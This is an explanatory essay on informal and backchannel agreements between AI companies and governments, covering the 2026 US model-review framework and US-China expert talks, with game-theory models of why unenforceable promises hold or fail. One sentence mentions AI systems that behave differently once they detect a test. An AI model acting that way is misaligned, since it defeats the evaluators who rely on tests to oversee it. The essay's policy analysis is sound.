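# Backchannel agreements between AI companies and governments: informal red lines, their legitimacy and their record in other technologies

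## What a backchannel agreement is and why parties choose one

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies met US officials at the White House and agreed to a procedure that lets the government examine their most capable models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the procedure. No law requires a company to take part, and the terms were still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

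Governments have long used similar informal agreements to settle dangerous questions. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) judged such agreements to be the most common and least studied form of cooperation between states. AI companies also make informal agreements, both with governments and with one another.

An *informal agreement* is a promise that the parties do not intend a court to enforce, whether or not it is written or public. A *backchannel agreement* is an understanding that the parties reach outside official negotiation or rule-making, usually with some or all of its terms unpublished. Many agreements are both, but an informal agreement does not have to involve a backchannel. In September 2026, for instance, President Trump and the heads of large AI companies openly signed voluntary safety standards, as CBS News reported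 in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

A *red line* is an act that a party says it will not commit or will not tolerate from another. For example, a company might refuse to sell its models for mass surveillance, or a government might threaten retaliation if a rival deploys a missile. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a company makes to a government or the public without being legally required to. Many of these promises concern *frontier models*, which are AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Since that level keeps rising, a promise about frontier models covers different systems from year to year, even if nobody amends it.

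Lipson says an agreement requires an exchange in which each side promises or does something in return (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007). A company that publishes a safety policy and gets nothing for it has made a commitment but not an agreement. If a government holds back a law because the company published the policy, the two have a bargain, even if the government's side of it is unwritten.

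Unspoken agreements are harder to identify. Two rivals may both show restraint because it is each one's best choice given what the other is doing (a Nash equilibrium). Lipson gives the example of the early Cold War, when the United States did not challenge Soviet control of Eastern Europe. In his view, American leaders had made no bargain and would have held back anyway, because intervention risked war and had little chance of success. In a real tacit agreement, each side gives something up because it expects the other to do the same. Lipson suggests watching how people react to a breach, because talk of betrayal, rather than mere surprise, is a sign that there was an agreement and not just a habit. Outsiders often have no better test, though it can mislead them because a rival may claim betrayal to gain an advantage.

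### Binding, written, public

Agreements differ in three separate ways: whether they are legally binding, whether they have an agreed text, and whether outsiders may read that text. People confuse the three because they go together in familiar cases, such as treaties, which are normally binding, written and public, and handshake deals, which are normally none of these. Many agreements have only one or two of these features.

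| Legally binding? | Agreed text? | Public? | AI example | Older example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unpublished terms of US defence contracts with AI companies | German–Soviet secret protocols (1939) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (2026) | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |
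| No | Yes | No | US review framework (August 2026) | US–Israeli intelligence accord (1951) |
| No | No | Yes | US–Chinese statements on human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Observance of the unratified SALT II limits (1980s) |
| No | No | No | None publicly known | US promise to remove missiles from Turkey (1962) |

The empty cell in the last row is weak evidence that no such AI agreement exists, because outsiders learn of a secret oral agreement only when someone discloses it.

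The table has no row for promises that are binding but unwritten, although international lawyers recognise them. Lipson points out that the law treats nearly every explicit promise between states as binding, whether oral or written, unless the parties clearly state otherwise. He thinks this legal category obscures the political choice that matters, which is whether to write the promise down, because a government that wants others to rely on its word will normally do so.

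Some of the yes-or-no answers are also approximate. SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, had a detailed text, but the Senate never ratified it, and the two governments had no joint document promising to observe it anyway. An agreement can also be partly public. Three AI developers commented on a draft of the August 2026 framework that the public has not seen, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it, so it is an informal agreement in the terms used above.

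### Who bargains with whom

Two governments can offer each other restraint, information and diplomatic recognition. They can threaten to match whatever the other side builds, stop cooperating on other matters, impose sanctions and, at the extreme, use force. No legislature or court above them limits what they may agree to, so, as Lipson remarks, any agreement that is possible between states is also permissible.

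A company and a government can offer and threaten different things. The company has the model and the engineers who understand it, so it can offer early access and expertise. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examine theirs before release, which is usually called *pre-release review*, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A company can also threaten to withhold cooperation, sue or lobby. The government can offer contracts and light regulation, and it can threaten to keep a product from reaching customers. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't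 publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Companies still have some room to bargain. The administration's May 2026 draft proposed giving the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer could share it with other partners. Some in industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed in June allowed up to 30. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Pressure from the companies may have led to the change, but the sequence alone cannot prove it.

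Competing companies have less to threaten one another with. They can offer equal restraint, warnings about attacks and a look at each other's safety practices. If a rival breaks its word, they can release their own product sooner or criticise the rival in public. They also face a legal obstacle that states do not, because domestic law forbids some private bargains outright. Lipson lists cartel price-fixing among them. A pact between AI developers to delay a product could raise a similar objection, whatever its motive. This matters in practice because several developers called in 2026 for the industry to pace frontier development, as Duball reported, and a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals.

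### Why states choose informality

Courts within a country enforce contracts, or at least make the party that breaks one pay, but nobody does this reliably between states. Lipson therefore calls the phrase "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in international affairs. On his account, a government that publicly signs and ratifies a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping its word, in order to get equally serious promises back. He then asks why governments so often settle for less if a treaty is the most credible promise available. He finds four reasons, each with a drawback.

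The simplest reason to choose a backchannel agreement is speed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years to complete, and SALT II took seven and then failed in the Senate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders needed terms within days, so they settled by exchanging letters and oral promises. Agreements made this quickly are less precise. An oral bargain can cover only a few points, and officials who later turn it into written orders may make honest mistakes that nobody catches until a dispute breaks out. It can also be unclear whether the person who made the promise had the authority to make it.

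Governments also value flexibility, especially when they cannot tell who will gain from an agreement in five years. The oil-exporting countries in OPEC keep their production quotas informal so that they can change them as the market moves, even though few agreements matter more to their economies. This flexibility makes partners less secure, because it also makes the agreement easier to abandon. States have intermediate options, such as treaties that expire after a few years or allow withdrawal on stated terms.

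A third attraction is that leaders can skip ratification. Under the US Constitution a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and an informal agreement moves power from the legislature to the executive. But the leader loses the benefits of a ratification debate, which shows foreign partners how strongly the agreement is supported and involves the legislators, officials and private groups who will defend it after the leader has left office.

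Parties also choose backchannel agreements for their low visibility. A quiet agreement spares a government embarrassment at home or before its allies, keeps other agencies out of the negotiation and sets less of a precedent. The parties also stake less of their reputation on it, so each has less reason to trust the other to keep it. Full secrecy has greater drawbacks. Before the First World War, Britain and France could not deter Germany with secret commitments because Germany did not know about them. Secrecy can even confuse the government that made the agreement. After the Second World War, West European governments agreed to help the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but insisted on secrecy because the embargo was unpopular with their voters. The US Congress never learned that they were cooperating, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut off aid to allies that did not cooperate.

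The same reasoning explains why the superpowers usually wrote their arms control agreements as treaties. Large weapons take years to build, and each side could watch the other's programmes with modern surveillance, so both could estimate several years ahead what they would give up under a limit. That made the greater credibility of a treaty worth having. Lipson expected more trouble where technology changes fast. AI changes fast, with developers releasing new models within months of one another, and an outsider cannot photograph a training run as a satellite photographs a missile silo. If he is right, governments and companies will keep preferring informal arrangements for AI even where they agree on the substance.

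He illustrates his argument with cases he chose himself. Koremenos (2014) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the argument.

### Which reasons apply to companies

The advantage of speed applies to AI with little change. Trump's June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, which is short by the standards of legislation. According to Forlini, the government was already working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model by model within those 60 days. A formal rule that took two years to write would have come too late for several generations of models.

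The flexibility of informal agreements carries over as well. A company can revise an informal promise about a technology it does not fully understand when it learns more. But it can also revise the promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and outsiders may find it hard to tell why it did.

Only the government side benefits from avoiding ratification, because a chief executive can usually commit a company with a signature, while an official may have to go through a legislature. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House calls AI giants to a closed-door meeting: is the American framework for regulating AI models settled?") that before the August 2026 meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and to call for open federal rules made with Congress. The company may later suffer from the government's decision to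 bypass Congress, since a later president or Congress has little stake in an arrangement it never debated.

Companies also value low visibility, but they worry about competitors, customers and their own staff, while governments worry about voters, allies and rival states. Unpublished terms can also give an advantage to the firms that have read them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made this complaint about the August framework, which officials had previewed mainly to large companies. But companies get little public credit for unpublished promises.

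Companies also want to make legislation look unnecessary, a motive that plays little part in Lipson's account. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the September pledge approvingly as a path towards self-regulation. Duball saw it as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law. On either reading, a company can gain more from a voluntary promise than it loses by restraining itself, provided the alternative is a stricter rule.

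The biggest difference is that a company and its own government could sign a contract that a judge would uphold, while states have to do without enforcement. So when a company and its government keep a promise informal, at least one of them prefers it that way. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) protects the US government's freedom with a clause, standard in such orders, under which the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States.

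Power partly determines which side's preference wins. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) studied standing bodies that states run informally and argued that when states disagree about how formal such a body should be, power helps decide the outcome. Koremenos cites the legal scholar Jacob Cogan's related argument that informal agreements let the parties adjust authority to differences in strength that they cannot admit on paper. Both arguments concern states, but they also fit a government that asks for voluntary cooperation while it holds the power to stop a sale. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the American review system amounts to "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national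 security.

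## How rival governments and AI companies talk outside official channels

The White House can call in the chief executive of an American AI company when it wants something from the company. Washington and Beijing have no such power over each other, and their armed forces have at times stopped talking altogether. Experts outside government have therefore carried out much of the early discussion between the two countries about limits on AI.

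Diplomats classify such contacts by who takes part. In *Track One*, governments talk to governments. *Track Two* talks are private discussions between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments, often hosted by a think tank or university. In *Track 1.5*, serving officials join the outside experts but attend in a personal capacity, so their remarks do not commit their ministries. The categories overlap in practice, because a retired general may know many serving officials, and many Chinese experts work at state-run institutions.

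Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, joined several Track Two discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly in these informal talks and feel no need to reach a public consensus. NPR also reported that expectations for the talks remain low because American officials worry mostly about cyber weaknesses and losing control of AI, while Chinese officials worry about the stability of their regime and making their own hardware.

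### From a private meeting to a leaders' statement

An idea that reaches a summit from a private meeting usually starts as a hypothetical question. Someone asks how the other side would react to a certain rule, or to talks on a subject. The idea may be their own, or an official may have quietly asked them to test it. The participants then go home and report the reaction.

Officials in each government then ask their own military and intelligence agencies whether they could accept the idea. They may also send it through a second group of experts to check whether the first answer was only one professor's opinion. If the idea passes these checks, officials from the two governments negotiate the details in formal talks, and the leaders announce the result. Until those talks begin, either government can drop the idea and deny having proposed it.

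China broke off direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. She told NPR that her side used Track Two dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss, and then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the military dialogue at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

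This is fairly good evidence that the process works as described, because Beran was one of the officials using it. She also claims only that Track Two helped work out the format of the talks, not that it persuaded Beijing to return. China may have been ready to return anyway. Her account still calls for some caution, because by 2026 she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several Track Two discussions.

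### Who deserves credit for the 2024 nuclear statement

In November 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track Two talks on military AI, makes a much stronger claim than Beran did. He told NPR that the leaders' statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

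Evidence besides his word supports one part of his account, that the talks came first. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had by then spent seven years in a Track Two dialogue on AI and national security, so his first meetings were in about 2019, well before the statement. But Edelman is a participant too, and the dates show only that the experts had time to influence their governments.

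Other evidence counts against Shanahan's claim. The Pentagon had already publicly promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Track Two did not have to persuade Washington in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government favored the restraint for its own reasons and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

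If they are right, Track Two could still have mattered in a smaller way, perhaps by convincing Chinese officials that the American request was not a trap or by supplying wording that both sides could accept. A dated paper from one of the dialogues with language that later appeared in the leaders' statement would be strong evidence for this, as would testimony from a Chinese official who took up the idea after hearing it from a colleague. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the private talks made the statement easier to reach, but "only possible" is too strong. Track Two's influence is hard to trace because governments can deny the talks, which is also what makes them useful.

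By Lipson's test, this agreement would probably not count as a bargain if both governments would have kept humans in control anyway. A limit is easiest to announce when neither side has to give anything up, and success with such a limit is little evidence that the same method could produce one that requires concessions.

### The company meetings in Geneva

AI companies have also used private talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. According to the newspaper, the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

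Less is known about what was discussed at the meetings. The newspaper described discussions of AI's risks and possible technical cooperation, and policy proposals that fed into the UN Security Council's debate on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. It did not report that any company promised to hold anything back. The meetings were a backchannel, but there is no public sign that they led to an agreement.

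The guest list also limited what the talks could achieve. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's large AI developers, did not take part. If the participants had agreed on a limit for new models, the American companies could have applied it to their own products, but these three Chinese companies would have had to learn of it secondhand.

The two governments' own AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 suffered from a different mismatch. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The delegations had come to discuss different things, and the meeting's formal status did little to keep the conversation from drifting into politics and trade.

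### The talks of 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of government talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could protect their systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

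Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he did not mention a protocol.

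The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had urged the governments to keep AI safety separate from the dispute over American export controls on chips, which is harder when trade negotiators host the talks.

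Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although US officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met. Each government then published its own list of results. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

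*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the White House and Chinese versions of the AI passage side by side, and they are almost identical. This suggests that officials had settled the wording together, even though the leaders signed no joint AI document. The main difference is the name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list says "AI" throughout.

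An incident line is meant to let one government warn the other quickly when something goes wrong with a model. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared it to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that the United States and China still had no shared criteria for when to send a warning or how to respond, so one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cited his argument and found that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would count as an incident. Officials may have settled this privately, but the line will be little use if the people who run the models do not know when to report a problem.

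Bessent gave the fullest public description of the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that it was their third meeting of the year. Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

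The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, they had extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to military force in general, which would be a large step. But the evidence is Bessent's own account in an interview, and his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "no major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second. Xi's call for human control is compatible with either version, or with no military agreement at all.

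In May, and again before and after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described more than the Chinese government confirmed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was exaggerating or Beijing preferred to leave its side of an understanding unstated. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Red lines now, or only contact between experts

Specialists disagree about how much these talks should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors.

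MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask for too much. They want government technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of risks, without trading concessions. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to describe an approach in which each country would test its models out of self-interest and tell the other what it had learned. The two sides might agree on red lines later, once they had regained a minimum of trust.

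James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, gave two other reasons to keep expectations modest at a Brookings event in October. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control talks would need. When someone asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, he replied, "The short answer is no." He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, also quoted Sheehan on problems that experts could discuss without any binding promise, such as how to test systems that behave differently once they detect a test.

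The modest plan also has a weakness, because rivalry affects technical exchange too. A government that explains how it tests a model for hacking ability also reveals something about what its models can do. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the dialogue for this reason. She said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talking gives the United States a view of China's successes and failures in AI, and that a country which stops talking loses its chance to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such remarks, which give them a reason to send guarded diplomats instead of engineers. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested avoiding this problem by starting with "selective sharing" about incidents, using information that is already public.

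Much of the disagreement depends on whether restraint would require a government to give anything up. Expert contact may be enough where each side would hold back on its own, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe both did on nuclear weapons, because neither government needs to rely on the other. Their approach offers less on cyber operations, where a government that holds back could lose an advantage to a rival that does not. Triolo's red lines address that harder problem, but they require both governments to be willing to make a sacrifice. NPR reported that a push by American AI companies in September for a global agreement to slow development was badly received in China, which suggests the two sides were far apart on making such a sacrifice.

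Private experts cannot make governments willing to negotiate. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a Track Two dialogue on economics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such talks help each side learn the other's red lines and likely reactions. He said they can buy time and prepare the ground but need government support in both countries. He saw a vacuum of leadership and said, "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum." Beran's case supports his view, as her ideas about military talks advanced because officials were waiting to negotiate on them. Kennedy spoke a week before the Washington summit. The leaders have since approved an official dialogue, and Chan said in October that this kind of "green light from the top" in Beijing matters even if the first talks are limited. The approval allows Chinese officials to engage but does not settle what they may give up.

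## Why an unenforceable promise is kept or broken

Suppose two governments, or two AI companies, agree to give something up. No court would enforce the agreement, and each party could gain by breaking it while the other kept it. Game theorists call breaking an agreement for one's own gain *defection*. An agreement can survive anyway if it is *self-enforcing*, which means that each party keeps its word because it would lose more than it would gain by defecting. A small model shows what this depends on.

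### One promise between two companies

Companies A and B promise each other not to release models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In each round, which might last a few months, each company either restrains itself or defects. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units.

| | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

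If the companies play only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000) defines it by the order T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R the reward for mutual restraint (3), P the punishment when both defect (1) and S the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone (0).

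Repetition helps because if one company defects today, the other may stop holding back tomorrow. The strength of this effect depends on two more numbers. The first, δ (delta), is the weight a company puts on the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff one round later is worth 0.81. The second, q, is the chance that the other company detects a defection in the round it happens. We assume that after a detection both companies defect forever, a strategy known as a *grim trigger*.

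A company that considers defecting once can then compare what it gains with what it risks:

- It gains T − R immediately.
- If the other company catches it, it gets P instead of R in every later round. The weights on those rounds are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1−δ), so the whole loss is (R−P)δ/(1−δ).
- The other company catches it with probability q, so the expected loss is q times that amount.

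The promise holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Dividing both by R − P gives the condition:

δq/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

The same condition applies to a company that plans to defect in every round until someone catches it, because each undetected defection leaves it facing the same choice as before. With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, and the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1+q).

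The contest may also end, for instance because a third company makes both products worthless. If it ends with probability h after each round, the next round takes place with probability 1 − h, and the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). For δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, it falls to 0.72.

| Chance of detection per round (q) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | With δ = 0.9 | With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2 |
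|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.1 | About 0.91 | Narrowly fails | Fails |

In the middle row, a promise that looked fairly safe fails once the companies think the contest might end. It would hold if they raised the chance of detection to about 39% per round, or if h were no higher than about 11%.

Economists reached the same result for price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers firms that face a probability ρ in each period of being wiped out by an outside innovator. The firms then behave as if their δ were only (1−ρ)δ, so collusion is harder to sustain where drastic innovation is likely. The same effect makes AI companies less likely to keep a promise.

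The value of δ depends on how fast the parties can react as well as on how patient they are. For rivals in constant contact, Axelrod suggests treating a round as the time one party needs to notice a change in the other's behaviour and respond. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.91 if a round lasts a year, but above 0.99 if it lasts a month.

### What the condition leaves out

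The condition does not include the sucker's payoff S, so the harm a company would suffer from the other side's defection has no effect on its own temptation to defect first. That harm does affect whether the company is willing to make the promise, and a party that fears ruin may refuse terms that both sides would have kept.

The model also allows only one agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, points out that an arms or trade treaty can always be arranged in many ways, so states must first bargain over which one to have. A party that expects an agreement to last has good reason to hold out for better terms. The example also makes the two companies equally strong, while a real leader and laggard would have different temptations.

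A promise that meets the condition can last, but it may not. Even when δ and q are high, a company that expects its rival to defect in every round should defect too. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory identifies the possible stable outcomes of an industry but does not predict which one will emerge. Private talks can therefore matter even though nobody can enforce their results, because they give each side a reason to expect restraint from the other. Sometimes the parties can settle on an obvious line without talking.

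### More than two parties

Most AI promises involve several companies, and the standard model of a price cartel shows why that makes them more fragile. Suppose n firms each get 1/n of a monopoly profit per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Staying in the cartel is worth (1/n)/(1−δ) of the monopoly profit and cheating is worth 1, so the cartel holds if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is harder to satisfy as n grows. Ivaldi and colleagues derive this result, which is the special case of the condition above where detection is certain and the right-hand side is n − 1.

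The threshold for δ is 0.50 for two firms and 0.83 for six. In a bigger group, cheating is more tempting because there are more customers to take from others, and loyalty is less rewarding because each member's share is smaller. If the other members notice a defection only a quarter of the time, six firms need a δ of about 0.95.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for AI companies. In the model, a firm that cheats wins every customer overnight, but an AI developer that breaks a promise does not. The number of companies still matters in other ways. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that violations are easier to see when there are only a few laboratories, but that setting up and verifying each deal still has a cost. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide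 scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. They find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster.

### How an agreement breaks down when everyone complied

The model so far includes no false accusations. In practice, a rival's AI system might suddenly improve because the rival secretly broke a limit on training or because its engineers found a better algorithm, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

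Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. Ivaldi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version by Jean Tirole, one of their co-authors. Two firms have agreed on a high price, but each sees only its own price and sales. In some periods demand vanishes by chance, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there was no demand or its partner undercut it.

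If the firms always gave each other the benefit of the doubt, each could cheat and blame the lost sales on bad luck. So whenever one of them sells nothing, they have to start a price war that lasts long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then return to the high price. This threat keeps both firms from cheating, so every price war is a response to bad luck. Each firm may even know that the other did not cheat, but they have to fight anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped punishing bad luck.

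With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a 10% chance per period that demand vanishes, a two-period price war is long enough to sustain the cartel. If the chance is 30%, the price war must last four periods. Above 50%, no price war is long enough.

The same thing can happen to the promise between companies A and B. Let f be the chance per round that a false alarm sets off the grim trigger although both companies kept their word, and let q now be the chance that an alarm sets it off in a round when one of them defects. The condition becomes:

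δ(q−f)/(1−δ(1−f)) ≥ (T−R)/(R−P)

With δ = 0.9, q = 0.25 and no false alarms, the left-hand side is 2.25, above the threshold of 1 for keeping the promise. It falls to about 1.24 if the false-alarm rate f is 0.05, and to 0.71 if f is 0.1, at which point the promise fails. False alarms weaken deterrence because a company has less to lose by cheating if it is likely to be punished even when it complies. The promise still holds at f = 0.05, but a grim trigger would end a perfectly kept agreement after 20 rounds on average. Better monitoring therefore has to reduce false alarms as well as detect more cheating.

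### What softer retaliation costs and buys

The obvious remedy is to punish less. Axelrod notes that a grim trigger can sustain cooperation in less favourable conditions than any other strategy, because no other threat is as severe. But it did badly in the two computer tournaments he ran between submitted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It came 7th of 14 in one and 52nd of 62 in the other, where it was the worst of the 39 strategies that never defected first. Some opponents occasionally defected to see what would happen, and the grim trigger then defected for the rest of the game, which lowered both players' scores.

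The tournaments put this strategy at some disadvantage because a program could not announce its threat in advance, as a government or company can in private talks. But announcing a threat does not solve the problem of honest mistakes.

*Tit for tat*, the best-known alternative, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. It punishes a defection once and then forgives it. In Axelrod's theorem, a player facing tit for tat can do no better than to play it too if δ is greater than both (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S). With the payoffs above, these are 0.50 and 0.67, so when everyone can see every move, forgiveness raises the threshold for δ from the grim trigger's 0.50 to 0.67.

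Tit for tat also handles mistakes poorly. If A defects by accident, B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and this can go on indefinitely. Two variants avoid this. A *generous* player lets some defections go unpunished, and a *contrite* player accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. But a contrite company has to know that it made a mistake, and its rival has to be able to tell contrition from weakness.

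Generosity makes restraint harder to sustain. If A and B ignore half of the defections they detect, the effective q falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the lowest workable δ rises from 0.80 to 0.89. They could instead punish every detected defection for a limited time. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.25, six rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating without the threat of permanent retaliation. After a false alarm, the companies lose six rounds of restraint and then resume it.

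How leniently to respond when cooperation fails depends on why it failed. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as trying to influence a rival's policy through one's own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. For example, a state might slow its deployment of a missile and watch whether its rival does the same. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared this method with negotiation and unilateral action, and considered four things that can go wrong: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control.

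The right response to an apparent breach depends on its cause. If a rival's staff exceeded a limit against orders, or one side misread an innocent act, harsh retaliation destroys an agreement that both leaders wanted. If the rival is bluffing, leniency rewards it. A party that bargains only through its actions can hardly find out which case it faces. Parties with a backchannel can at least ask before they retaliate, although a guilty rival will have an excuse ready.

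### Which values fit AI

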